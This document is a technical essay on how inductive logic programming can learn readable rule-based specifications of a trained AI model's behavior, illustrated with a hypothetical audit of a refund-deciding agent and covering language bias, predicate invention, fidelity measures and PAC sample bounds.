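# What inductive logic programming teaches about learning interpretable specifications of AI behavior

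## Inductive logic programming and specifications of what a model does

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns logical rules from positive and negative examples of a concept, together with background facts about the objects involved. The rules have an if-then form that a person can read and a computer can run. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) gives an example from drug design, in which an ILP system used facts about which chemical groups sit at which positions in a molecule to learn rules for when one drug is more active than another.

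ILP can be applied to a trained AI model as it is to molecules. A neural network doesn't come with a readable account of what it decides in which situations, but its decisions are easy to record, and each recorded decision can serve as an example for ILP. From enough examples, an ILP system might produce a behavioral specification, a set of rules describing what the model does. The specification is useful only if it matches the model closely and people can read and check it. How well ILP can produce such a specification depends on every step, from the choice of vocabulary to the final comparison with the model.

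### Facts, rules and entailment

In a hypothetical case, an online shop uses an AI agent to decide refund requests, and the agent can look up customer records. Nobody wrote down the agent's criteria; they are whatever the model learned in training. An auditor wants to know when the agent refuses a refund.

The auditor starts with facts. `late(r1)` means that request r1 arrived after the refund deadline, and `customer(r1,ann)` means that Ann made request r1. Here `late` and `customer` are predicates, which name a property or a relation, and the items in brackets are their arguments. Names of particular things begin with a small letter, and variables, which can stand for anything, begin with a capital.

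Unknown to the auditor, the agent refuses a request in two cases. Rule A covers one of them:

`refuse(R) :- late(R), customer(R,C), standard(C).`

The sign `:-` means "if" and each comma means "and", so the rule means that the agent refuses request R if R is late, some customer C made R, and C has a standard rather than a premium account. The part before `:-` is the head of the rule, and the part after it is the body. Each item in the body is a literal, which is a predicate applied to its arguments. A literal can also be negated, as in `not late(R)`, which holds whenever `late(R)` cannot be proved from the facts and rules. Most ILP systems make this closed-world assumption, treating whatever they cannot prove as false.

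Rule B covers the other case:

`refuse(R) :- customer(R,C), same_address(C,D), flagged(D).`

In plain English, the agent refuses request R if the customer who made it, C, lives at the same address as another customer, D, whom the shop has flagged for suspected fraud. C may have done nothing wrong. For 0.5% of requests, this is the agent's only reason to refuse.

A set of statements entails another statement if every way of making the whole set true also makes the other statement true. Suppose the records contain `late(r1)`, `customer(r1,ann)` and `standard(ann)`. Substituting `r1` for `R` and `ann` for `C` turns the body of rule A into these three facts, so the facts and the rule together entail `refuse(r1)`. A computer can do this matching mechanically, and a person can do it by hand. This is much of the appeal of logical rules as specifications, although whether people understand the rules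 they read is an empirical question.

### The learning task

Learning runs the other way, from the consequences back to the rules. In the most common version of the task, as Cropper and Dumančić define it, the learner has background knowledge B, a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples, and a hypothesis space, meaning all the rule sets it is allowed to propose. It must find a hypothesis H in that space such that

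- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every positive example e (H is complete), and
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every negative example e (H is consistent),

where ⊨ stands for "entails" and ∪ joins the two sets of statements. For the refund agent, the refusals are the positive examples and the approvals are the negative ones. Five requests are enough to show the task at work.

| Request | Customer | Late | Standard account | Agent's decision |
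|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Ann | yes | yes | refuse |
| r2 | Ben | yes | no | approve |
| r3 | Cara | no | no | refuse |
| r4 | Dev | no | yes | approve |
| r5 | Gus | no | no | approve |

The background knowledge also records that Cara shares an address with Eli, whom the shop has flagged, and that Dev shares one with Fay, whom the shop has not flagged. Ann, Ben and Gus live alone.

The hypothesis `refuse(R) :- late(R)` is inconsistent because it entails a refusal for Ben, whose request the agent approved, and incomplete because it entails none for Cara. Rule A alone is consistent but incomplete, because it also entails no refusal for Cara. A rule that refuses everyone who shares an address entails Cara's refusal but also, wrongly, Dev's. Rules A and B together entail the refusals of r1 and r3 and no others, so they solve the task.

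Rules A and B are not the only solution. The two statements `refuse(r1)` and `refuse(r3)` also satisfy the definition, but they predict nothing about the next request. A more troublesome rule set keeps rule A and replaces `flagged(D)` in rule B with `not standard(C)`. It fits all five requests, but it refuses premium customers who share an address with anybody. Muggleton (1991), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, calls the problem under-constrained because infinitely many hypotheses may fit the same observations, so choosing among them requires something besides logic. The choice depends partly on the language bias (the restrictions that define the hypothesis space), partly on a preference for small rule sets, and partly on collecting more examples. The strict definition also assumes clean data, and most systems relax it to tolerate noise, meaning examples that the intended rules do not fit.

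Around 1970, according to Sammut's *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming*, Gordon Plotkin, then a doctoral student in Edinburgh, took up a colleague's suggestion that an operation used in automatic proof might have a useful counterpart for induction. The counterpart finds the most specific statement that covers two given statements. For example, it generalizes `late(r1)` and `late(r2)` to `late(R)`. Plotkin's thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, proved that any two clauses have such a least general generalization when there is no background knowledge. With background knowledge, there is in general no finite one, and this negative result led Ehud Shapiro to search in the opposite direction, from general rules to specific ones. Shapiro's *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (1981) described a learner that conjectures a theory and revises it when a fact refutes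 it. He implemented it in the logic programming language Prolog. Muggleton named the field inductive logic programming in 1991 and placed it at the intersection of logic programming and machine learning. He acknowledged that Plotkin and Shapiro had both proved that their methods would arrive at a correct theory in the limit, but that both systems were very inefficient and had worked only on very limited problems.

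### A relation between two customers

Muggleton argued for the new field on the grounds that the learners then succeeding commercially could not handle areas where the knowledge is essentially about relations between things. One of these learners, ID3, builds decision trees from a fixed set of attributes attached to each example. Its input is in effect a table with one row per example and one column per attribute, and each branching point in the tree tests one column. The method's successes included a system with 30,000 rules for configuring fire-protection equipment in buildings.

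The refund agent is a small example of this difficulty. In the table of five requests, Cara and Gus have the same entries under "Late" and "Standard account", but the agent refused Cara and approved Gus. No decision tree over those two columns can get both right, however deep it is, because identical entries always lead to the same leaf. Adding more rows would not help either. The two requests are distinguished by a fact about Eli, who did not make a request.

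An engineer can repair the table by adding a column, "shares an address with a flagged customer", after which a tree needs only one extra question. This works because the engineer already suspects rule B and has computed its body in advance as the new column. Without that suspicion, the engineer would have many columns to try. If the records held ten relations between customers (same address, same payment card and so on) and twenty properties of a customer, there would be 200 columns of the form "stands in this relation to someone with that property", and 2,000 for chains of two relations. Alternatively, the engineer can give every customer in the database a pair of columns, one for "shares an address with this person" and one for "this person is flagged". Rule B then becomes a disjunction with one part per customer, and it needs another part whenever somebody opens an account. Cropper and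 Dumančić make the same point with addition, which takes n³ features to represent in a table over n numbers but one line in a logic program.

In logic, rule B takes three literals. The learner can find the combination itself if it has `same_address` and `flagged` as separate predicates. But if the auditor doesn't load customers' addresses into the background knowledge, neither an ILP system nor a tree can learn rule B.

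### Descriptions and requirements

Rules A and B describe what the agent does, without implying that it should. The shop's managers might well be appalled by rule B, but it would still be a correct description.

A requirement can use the same notation. Cropper and Dumančić give an example from banking:

`:- lend(A,B), parent_company(A,C), parent_company(B,C).`

A rule without a head is a constraint, and it forbids its body from ever holding: company A must not lend to company B if the same parent company C owns both. They present such constraints as a way for a user to keep a learner from proposing impossible rules, but the form suits a policy equally well. Suppose the shop has promised that it will never turn down a request that arrives on time. The promise becomes `:- refuse(R), not late(R).`

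To check a description, one puts a request to the agent, works out what the rules entail for the same request, and sees whether the two agree. Where they disagree, the description is wrong. To check the requirement, one looks for a case that breaks it, and if there is one, the agent's behavior is at fault. One can search for such a case by trying requests on the agent and watching for a forbidden refusal. If a description is available, one can search the rules instead, which takes much less work. Rule A can never break the promise, because its body contains `late(R)`, but Rule B can, as it does for Cara's request. The agent's records have no bearing on whether the promise was a sensible one to make.

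### Fidelity

The usual measure of how well a description matches a model is fidelity. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described the task as taking a trained neural network and producing a description that is "comprehensible, yet classifies instances in the same way as the network". They measured fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which their extracted decision tree and the network gave the same classification. More generally, if f(x) is the model's output on input x and H(x) is the rules' output, fidelity is the probability that H(x) = f(x) when x comes from a stated distribution. Under the closed-world assumption, the rules give an output for every request, because a request counts as approved unless they entail a refusal.

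Fidelity is separate from accuracy, which compares outputs with the right answers. On a task of recognizing promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, Craven and Shavlik's trees classified 87.6% of test examples correctly but agreed with the networks on only 85.7%. On heart-disease data, their accuracy was 81.8% and their fidelity 94.1%. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found simple stand-ins for neural networks that had high fidelity but predicted the data worse than a plain linear model trained on it directly. A faithful explanation of a network may therefore be a poor guide to the world. This matters less for an audit, because the auditor is asking about the model, and a description that corrected the model's mistakes would be a bad one.

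The distribution of inputs used to measure fidelity matters a great deal. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) defines fidelity as agreement with the model being explained under a specified evaluation distribution, and shows why a single figure can mislead. Overall disagreement averages the disagreement in each region of the inputs, weighted by how often inputs fall there, so a region that few inputs fall in barely affects it. In one experiment, simple models imitated a neural network around 50 points on its decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighborhoods, but 0.1094, about twice as large, close to the points the simple models were supposed to explain. The data were synthetic and two-dimensional, so the factor of two may not carry over to other models, but any overall average will be weighted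 in the same way.

Suppose the refund agent's auditor has found only rule A. Rule A and the agent agree on 99.5% of requests and disagree on the remaining 0.5%, which the agent refuses because of rule B alone. The fidelity is 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 0 = 99.5%, even though the description lacks one of the agent's two reasons for refusing. Computing fidelity separately for each kind of output would make the gap easier to see, because 50 missed refusals are a larger share of the refusals than of all 10,000 requests. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, records this practice for unbalanced data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes stricter methods that, instead of averaging, require the description and the model to give the same output on every input in the domain of interest, and intermediate ones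 that require this only on plausible inputs. Rule A alone fails either test, since people who share an address with a flagged customer are plausible.

The missing half percent can also reverse an auditor's conclusion about whether the agent meets a requirement. The shop promises never to refuse a request that arrives on time. Rule A is consistent with that promise, so an auditor who relied on it would report that the agent keeps the promise, though no single request could confirm this. But the agent breaks the promise whenever someone in Cara's position applies before the deadline. An auditor who had rule B would see this violation in the rule's body and know which request to try, and a single refusal would confirm it.

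## Choosing the predicates and the form of the rules

An ILP system can find rule B only if the auditor has supplied `same_address` and `flagged` and has allowed rules long enough to use both. The auditor makes these choices before the search starts, and together they form the language bias. The system has too many rule sets to search if the restrictions are too loose, but restrictions that are too tight exclude the rules that describe the agent. Cropper and Dumančić count this trade-off among the main reasons ILP isn't more widely used.

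### Restrictions on the rules

The first five declarations in the table use the notation of Popper, a current ILP system. The last is a metarule, which some other systems use as a template for rules.

| What the auditor restricts | Declaration | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates | `body_pred(flagged,1).` | any predicate without a line like this |
| Types of arguments | `type(same_address,(person,person)).` | `refuse(R) :- same_address(R,D), flagged(D).` |
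| Inputs and outputs | `direction(same_address,(in,out)).` | `refuse(R) :- late(R), same_address(C,D).` |
| Length of a rule | `max_body(3).` | any rule with four body literals |
| Number of rules | `max_clauses(4).` | any set of five rules |
| Shape of a rule | `P(A) :- Q(A,B), S(B,C), T(C).` | rule A |

In the first line, 1 is the number of arguments that `flagged` takes. The type declaration prevents the learner from building rules that test whether a request lives at somebody's address. The direction declaration makes the first argument of `same_address` an input, so its variable must already occur in the head or in an earlier literal. The rule in the third row breaks this condition because nothing connects C to the request. It would refuse every late request if any two people in the database shared an address.

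Mode declarations, the most popular form of language bias according to Cropper and Dumančić, pack several of these restrictions into one line:

`modeb(*,same_address(+person,-person)).`

Here `modeb` permits the predicate in the body of a rule, and `+` marks an input and `-` an output. The first argument, called the recall, limits how many answers the system considers for the literal, and `*` means no limit. For `customer`, the auditor can set the recall to 1 because each request comes from one customer. A third sign, `#`, stands for a particular constant. The learner needs the `#` in `modeb(*,lives_in(+person,#city))` to express a rule against customers from Leeds, because it lets the rule name the city.

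Types alone greatly reduce the number of possible rule bodies. The auditor has five predicates (`late`, `standard`, `flagged`, `customer` and `same_address`) and three variables, R, C and D. If any variable can fill any argument, there are 27 different literals and 3,303 bodies of at most three literals. If R must be a request and C and D must be people, only 11 literals and 231 bodies remain.

In a metarule, the capital letters before the brackets are placeholders that the learner replaces with predicates. Substituting `refuse`, `customer`, `same_address` and `flagged` into the template in the table gives rule B. Rule A has a different shape, so it needs a second template, `P(A) :- Q(A), S(A,B), T(B).` If an auditor supplied only the first template, the learner would never find rule A, however many examples it had. Metarules require less knowledge of the data than mode declarations do, but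 Cropper and Dumančić report that nobody has a general way to decide which metarules a given task needs.

### Inventing a predicate

Sometimes the records contain the right information in an inconvenient form. Suppose the shop's database has no `same_address`, only `lives_at(C,H)`, which links customer C to house H. Rule B then needs five body literals:

`refuse(R) :- customer(R,C), lives_at(C,H), lives_at(D,H), different(C,D), flagged(D).`

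This exceeds the limit of three. A system capable of predicate invention can split the rule in two:

`refuse(R) :- customer(R,C), inv(C,D), flagged(D).`

`inv(C,D) :- lives_at(C,H), lives_at(D,H), different(C,D).`

The system introduces the predicate `inv`, which occurs in neither the examples nor the background knowledge, and learns its definition together with the rule that uses it. Cropper and Dumančić's standard example is defining "grandparent". With only `mother` and `father`, the definition takes four rules and 12 literals. With an invented predicate that means "parent", it takes three rules and seven literals, and most systems find small rule sets more easily than large ones.

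Most early attempts at predicate invention failed. A system has to decide when to invent a new predicate, how many arguments it should have, and whether to keep it. In one approach, the user declares the number and types of the arguments in advance, but a user who already knows these has little need for the system to invent the predicate.

Even when predicate invention succeeds, the new predicate has no meaningful name, which makes the program harder to understand and debug. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using language models to name such predicates. The auditor still has to compare the name with the definition. If a language model named `inv` "family", the refund rule would seem to be about relatives, when it also applies to flatmates.

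### The size of the hypothesis space

Suppose the auditor's declarations allow 20 different body literals, at most three per rule, and at most four rules. The order of literals doesn't matter, so the number of possible bodies is

C(20,1) + C(20,2) + C(20,3) = 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A hypothesis is a set of one to four rules with these bodies, which gives

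C(1350,1) + C(1350,2) + C(1350,3) + C(1350,4) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹

rule sets. With 40 literals instead of 20, there are 10,700 bodies and about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ rule sets. Doubling the vocabulary has multiplied the space by about 4,000. A computer that tested a million rule sets per second would get through the smaller space in 38 hours and the larger one in 17 years. Longer rules are expensive too: with 20 literals and up to four per rule, there are about 6 × 10¹³ rule sets.

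No practical system tests every rule set, and many of them are pointless anyway. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2026), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, describe a program called Shrinker that looks for pointless rules in the background knowledge alone, before the search starts. It removes four kinds of rule, each of which has a counterpart in the refund case:

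- A rule whose body can never hold, such as one that requires a customer to have both a standard and a premium account.
- A rule with a literal that other literals already imply. If C shares an address with D, then D shares one with C, so a rule needs only one of the two.
- A rule that looks up the same thing twice. `customer(R,C), customer(R,D)` is redundant because one request has one customer.
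- A rule with a literal that is always true. In `refuse(R) :- late(R), customer(R,C)`, the second literal adds nothing, since every request has a customer.

The best hypothesis is the one with the fewest errors on the training examples and, among those, the fewest literals. Cropper and colleagues proved that removing pointless rules never removes a best hypothesis. They then ran Popper with and without Shrinker on 419 tasks, including drug design, games and visual puzzles, and gave Shrinker ten seconds per task. Learning was significantly faster on 178 tasks, by an average of 20.1 minutes or 81%, and slower on 18, by an average of 1.2 seconds. On one game task, learning time fell from 10 hours to 33 seconds. Redundant literals of the second kind accounted for most of the time saved. Accuracy fell on 24 tasks and rose on 15. Cropper and colleagues attribute most of the losses to Popper's restriction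 that a variable cannot appear twice in the same literal.

The guarantee has conditions that matter in an audit. Shrinker treats the background knowledge as complete and free of errors. If the shop's records contain no flagged premium customers, it discards every rule that requires a customer to be both flagged and premium. That does no harm on these records, but the agent may have a rule for such customers that will apply later. The proof also doesn't cover rules with negated literals such as `not standard(C)`. *Learning Logic Programs By Discovering Where Not to Search* (Cropper and Hocquette, 2023) describes an earlier version that checked a fixed list of properties, such as whether two predicates exclude each other, and cut learning times by up to 97%. Mode declarations cannot express many of these properties.

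The search also wastes effort on copies of the same rule with different variable names. `refuse(R) :- customer(R,D), same_address(D,C), flagged(C)` is rule B with C and D swapped. Recognizing all such duplicates is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure, a problem with no known fast general method. *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2025) uses a faster test that catches some of them. The test puts the variables in a fixed order, here R, C, D, and rejects a rule if one of its literals skips a variable that doesn't appear in any literal earlier in the same ordering. The literal `customer(R,D)` skips C, so the test rejects the swapped version and keeps rule B. At least one version of every rule passes, so the test never removes a rule altogether.

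This reduced Popper's total learning time on 128 of 449 tasks and increased it on 12. The benefit grows with the number of variables. On one task with nine variables per rule, Popper spent 17 seconds generating hypotheses with the test and hit the one-hour limit without it. These savings let an auditor use a larger vocabulary, but neither method can supply a missing predicate.

### Predicates for text, images and activations

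So far, all the facts about the refund agent have come from a database. If the agent also reads customers' messages, its decisions may depend on tone or on a threat to call a lawyer, and the database records neither. Something has to turn the messages into facts before ILP can start.

The traditional solution is a hand-written feature map, a program that computes each predicate from the raw input. For example, the auditor could define `mentions_lawyer(M)` by a list of words. Anyone can inspect such a definition, but writing many of them takes expert time. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025) gives the example of protein research, where specialists must define predicates for atomic distances and amino acid properties, then encode the data by hand, before a system can learn rules about binding sites. Experts also write predicates only for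 the properties they think of.

Yang and colleagues use language models to choose the predicates and the form of the rules. One model reads sample texts and proposes the predicates, their types and directions, and limits on rule length. Another checks the proposal for missing, redundant and irrelevant predicates, while ordinary code checks the syntax. After at most five rounds, a third model translates each text into facts, and an ILP system learns the rules.

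They tested the method on descriptions of shoes, where every predicate concerns a single object, and on Zendo, a game whose rules also involve relations between pieces. They flipped 10% of the training labels. With the two best language models, the learned rules classified 88.3% of test cases correctly on the shoes and 81.3% on Zendo. A rival method, in which a language model writes and refines the rules, reached 98.3% on the shoes but no more than 60.0% on Zendo. Logical search therefore did better where relations mattered, as they do in rule B. However, the researchers had generated the texts from logical facts using templates, so a suitable predicate always existed, which is not guaranteed for real customer messages.

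Language models can also invent predicates that are not in the data. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine kinds of poker hand, disguised as trains so that the models would not recognize the game. The ILP system had three basic predicates, which listed each train's cars and gave each car's shape and load. In each of up to three rounds, a language model received five positive and two negative examples and proposed new predicates in Prolog. Prolog then ran these predicates on a sample of examples and returned the results, separated into positive and negative cases, so that the model could check whether a predicate distinguished the two. A trial counted as a success only if the ILP system then learned the correct rule.

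| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ILP alone | 0 of 9 concepts |
| With predicates from a language model, unchecked | 58% |
| With the language model criticizing its own predicates | 73% |
| With Prolog running the predicates on examples | 80% |
| The same, without predicates saved from earlier tasks | 67% |

The percentages are averages over seven language models with 45 trials each. When the researchers gave each card a fixed position, which makes the problem easier but less realistic, ILP alone learned six of the nine concepts. Running the predicates on examples helped more than self-criticism, and an auditor could likewise run predicates on the agent's decisions. This test shows whether a predicate separates refusals from approvals, but not whether the agent uses it. On a small sample, `same_address` and a predicate that is only correlated with it could both pass. Yu and colleagues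 could recognize the correct rule because they knew the definitions of the poker hands, but an auditor doesn't know the agent's rule in advance.

Another approach takes predicates from inside the model. In a convolutional image classifier, each kernel is a small filter that responds to some pattern in the picture. *ERIC* (2020) turned each kernel's output into a yes-or-no value, treated it as a predicate, and extracted rules that connect the kernels. NeSyFOLD, described in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), does this for the last layer of kernels with a rule learner called FOLD-SE-M. At first a rule may identify kernels only by number, as in "an image belongs to this class if kernel 12 is active and kernel 40 is not." To name kernel 12, NeSyFOLD uses images in which people have outlined and labeled the objects. If the regions where the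 kernel responds mostly overlap with beds, NeSyFOLD names the predicate "bed".

Both methods need each kernel to stand for one thing, which ERIC explicitly assumes. Sawant and Krejčí explain that this often fails because networks can store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which is called superposition. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, and a predicate named after one of them is wrong whenever the neuron is responding to another. Sparse autoencoders decompose a network's activations into a larger number of features that are easier to interpret. These features are better candidates for predicates, though their names also need testing.

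Concept induction replaces the single name with a logical description. It treats inputs that strongly activate a neuron as positive examples and those that barely activate it as negative ones, then searches for an expression that separates them. This is the ILP task applied to one neuron, usually in a related notation called description logic. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) applies the method to classifiers that can often identify plants or their diseases from small patches of background. The aim is to find which visual properties of those patches the neurons respond to.

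The researchers started with 338 measurements of each patch, covering texture, edges, shape and similar properties, and divided the range of each measurement into intervals. A statement such as "this texture measurement lies between 0.105 and 0.150" was a predicate. For each neuron, the positive examples were patches that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation, and the negative examples were patches that produced some activation but no more than 20% of the maximum. They discarded the patches in between. The learner had 60 seconds to find an expression, using 70% of the images.

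Dalal and colleagues tested the expression on the other 30%. Matching patches had to activate the neuron more strongly than the others, with p below 0.05 on a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two groups. The size of the difference, measured by Cliff's delta, also had to be at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly chosen matching patch activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen non-matching one, minus the probability that it activates the neuron less. Without ties, a delta of 0.33 means that the matching patch activates the neuron more about two times out of three.

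They attempted 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements. Of these, 48,013 produced an expression they could test, and 13,164 passed, which is 27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of all attempts. On average, 40.2% of the tested combinations passed in the middle layers and only 12.0% in the deep ones. The deep layers are closest to the decision, so an auditor would most want labels for the neurons there. But the low pass rate may be due as much to the vocabulary as to the neurons. Earlier studies described images by the objects in them and obtained meaningful labels for the last hidden layer of a scene classifier, whereas the learner in this study could describe images mainly by textures and edges. Passing the test also shows only that the neuron responds to a property. Showing that the response affects the decision requires intervening on the neuron.

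Most systems that learn rules from images are told what each image shows, which makes their task easier. Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, call this label leakage. Their system, γILP, avoids it by grouping similar images into clusters and treating the clusters as its objects. When it has no relations to work with, it learns rules with placeholder predicates. It then collects the images that each variable stands for, and a multimodal language model describes the relation between them. A name that comes from images is based on more evidence than one that comes only from the text of the rules, but a second model still writes it, and that model's mistakes will look like facts about the first model.

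### A missing predicate

Suppose the auditor of the refund agent forgets to load `same_address`. The learner still has to account for the 50 refusals, out of 10,000 requests, that only rule B explains, so it builds rules from other predicates that tend to correlate with a shared address. People who live together often share a payment card, a phone number or a device. The table uses invented figures to show what the learner might produce.

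| Rules | Wrong answers in 10,000 | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 50 | 99.50% |
| plus "shares a payment card with a flagged customer" | 33 | 99.67% |
| plus "shares a phone number with a flagged customer" | 27 | 99.73% |
| plus "shares a device with a flagged customer" | 25 | 99.75% |
| Rules A and B | 0 | 100% |

The payment card rule correctly predicts 20 of the 50 refusals but wrongly predicts refusal for three people who share a card and live apart. The phone rule adds eight correct predictions and two mistakes, and the device rule adds four correct predictions and two mistakes. Each rule is as long as rule B but improves the description less than the one before. A rule set that keeps growing while fidelity stalls is the typical symptom of a missing predicate. The description is also misleading, because the managers might accept a rule about shared payment cards as a sensible precaution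 against fraud but object strongly if they knew that the agent was penalizing people for their flatmates.

Errors in the data can also make fidelity stall, so the auditor should look for more direct evidence, namely pairs of requests that have the same description in the chosen vocabulary but that the agent decided differently. Cara's and Gus's requests in the two-column table are such a pair. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same request, every such pair proves that the vocabulary is missing something.

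Yu and colleagues built an automatic check into ADVENT. The check picks a few positive examples and, for each one, looks for a rule that also covers at least one other. If it finds no such rule for any of them, it signals that the system needs new predicates. This would not help the refund auditor, because for any refusal that follows from rule A, the check would find a rule that covers many others. The danger in an audit is a vocabulary that explains nearly everything, and the check would not detect it.

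### Too many predicates

Loading everything in the database as a precaution slows the search, as the counts above suggest. Cropper and Dumančić report that irrelevant background knowledge makes learning worse in practice and that few researchers have studied the problem. Extra predicates can also help. In ADVENT, the saved predicates raised the success rate from 67% to 80%. They had meaningful names, and the language model could use the names and definitions to pick out the ones that suited the new task.

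The other symptom is that several different rule sets fit equally well. The auditor's first five requests can divide into refusals and approvals in only 2⁵ = 32 ways, so with 1,350 possible bodies, at least 43 must give the same answers on all five requests. With 10,700 bodies, at least 335 must. More examples separate many of them, but they separate two predicates only if one holds without the other in some example. If every household in the records also shares a phone number, `same_phone` will fit as well as `same_address` even after ten thousand more requests from the same households.

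If a learner returns only one rule set, the auditor can't tell that others of the same size fit equally well. The auditor can instead have it return all the smallest rule sets that fit, and check where they disagree. If one uses addresses and another uses phone numbers, the auditor can test the agent with a request from someone who shares an address but not a phone number with a flagged customer.

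### What the vocabulary can hide

A missing predicate usually leaves some trace in the fidelity, but a predicate that is too convenient leaves none. Suppose the shop's own staff supply the vocabulary, and it includes `high_risk(C)`, which their software computes for each customer. The learner may then return

`refuse(R) :- customer(R,C), high_risk(C).`

together with rule A. If the software marks a customer as high-risk exactly when they share an address with a flagged customer, this description has 100% fidelity, and it is shorter than rule B. It also sounds reasonable, since few readers would object to a shop that refuses high-risk customers. The objectionable part has moved from the rule into the definition of the predicate, which the auditor may never have seen.

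The restrictions can have the same effect even when nobody intends it. In the study by Dalal and colleagues, a language model chose which families of measurements to try at each layer. It reserved the color histogram for early layers, which the study did not analyze, so none of the labels could refer to that measurement. A reader who saw only the labels might conclude that the neurons ignore the distribution of colors, although nobody had tested this.

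A behavioral specification should therefore list all its predicates, define them in terms of the raw records, and state the limits on the rules. The auditor can then replace `high_risk(C)` with its definition and see rule B. If a predicate comes from a neural network and has no definition to substitute, the best alternative is to test its name on new cases, for example by having people judge whether the name applies and comparing their answers with the predicate's value.

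## How many examples are needed and which rules can be learned efficiently

After choosing the vocabulary and the form of the rules, the auditor has to decide how many of the agent's decisions to collect. For the refund agent, a few hundred are enough, according to the theory of PAC learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The harder problem is computational, because finding rules that fit those decisions can take far longer than collecting them.

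### Probably approximately correct learning

In "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the learner receives m examples, drawn independently from some distribution and labeled by an unknown target, and returns a hypothesis. Here the target is the agent, so the error of a hypothesis is one minus its fidelity on that distribution.

The auditor chooses an error ε that the hypothesis should stay below and an acceptable probability δ of missing that goal. The probability δ can't be zero, because an unlucky sample might contain only late requests. A class of rule sets is PAC learnable if some learner can meet any choice of ε and δ, given enough examples, for every target in the class and every distribution of examples.

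Suppose the hypothesis space H is finite and contains a rule set that matches the agent exactly, and the learner returns any rule set that fits all m examples. The learner can fail only if some rule set with an error of ε or more fits all the examples by chance.

1. A particular bad rule set agrees with the agent on one random request with probability at most 1 − ε. It agrees on m independent requests with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm).
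2. There are at most |H| bad rule sets, so the probability that at least one of them fits every example is at most |H|e^(−εm).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the number of examples that is enough:

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 20 literals, the refund auditor has about 1.4 × 10¹¹ possible rule sets, a number whose natural logarithm is 25.65. For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives (25.65 + 3.00)/0.05 = 573 examples. Doubling the literals to 40 multiplies the number of rule sets by about 4,000 but raises the number of examples by only 29%, to 739, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of rule sets. A large vocabulary therefore requires few extra examples, although searching it takes a lot of computation.

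Preferring short rule sets can reduce the number of examples further. *On the non-efficient PAC learnability of conjunctive queries* (ten Cate, Funk and colleagues, 2022) restates a bound for learners that return a hypothesis that fits the examples and is no longer than the target. If writing down the target takes n bits, (n ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/ε examples are enough, regardless of how many longer hypotheses the space contains. Picking one literal out of 20 takes 4.3 bits, so the six literals of rules A and B take 26. Allowing 30 bits in total, to leave room for marking where each rule ends, gives 490 examples.

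The first formula is useless if rules can contain arbitrary numbers, as in "refuse if the order was worth more than x", because the space is then infinite. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces ln|H|. It is the largest number of examples that the hypotheses can divide into positive and negative in every possible way. For the rule about order values it is 1, since no choice of x refuses an order worth £50 and approves one worth £80. *How (and when) can you fit examples to logic-based hypothesis classes* (2026) explains that learning is efficient in the number of samples exactly when the VC dimension is finite. It also proves that, for many common number systems, finding a fitting formula takes time polynomial in the size of the sample.

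The guarantee can still fail when rules combine numbers with relations. Funk, Jung and Voellmer (2026), in *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics*, studied a learner that turns every numerical value in the data into a separate predicate. In the refund case, such a learner could build the condition "this customer once placed an order worth exactly £37.12", which is short but can single out one customer. With enough orders and enough values, such conditions can fit any division of the customers, so a good fit is no evidence that the rule will hold for new ones. Funk and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds if either the number of possible values or the number of objects related to each object has a fixed limit. An auditor can impose the first limit by grouping order values into a few price bands.

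### Errors that the guarantee allows

A trained model may not follow any rule set in the space exactly. The learner can then only look for the rule set with the lowest error, which is called agnostic PAC learning. In this setting, *Complexity of Clique-Guarded First-Order Logic with Counting* (2026) defines ε as how far the returned hypothesis may be from an optimal one.

To compare the rule sets reliably, the auditor needs a good estimate of every rule set's error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the error of one rule set on m examples differs from its true error by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). Multiplying by |H| and solving for m as before gives

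m = (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

With 20 literals and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 5,900 examples, ten times as many as in the exact case. The rule set with the lowest estimated error could still have a true error ten points higher than that of the best rule set, if the estimate is five points too low for the former and five points too high for the latter. To reduce this gap to five points, the auditor has to estimate every error to within 2.5 points, which takes about 23,500 examples.

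Even in the exact case, 573 examples may not reveal rule B. Setting ε to 0.05 requires only a fidelity above 95%, and rule A alone has 99.5%. On average, 573 requests include about three that the agent refuses because of rule B alone, and there is a 5.7% chance (0.995⁵⁷³) that they include none. If they include three, a learner that must fit every example has to account for them, but it may do so with a rule about payment cards instead of rule B.

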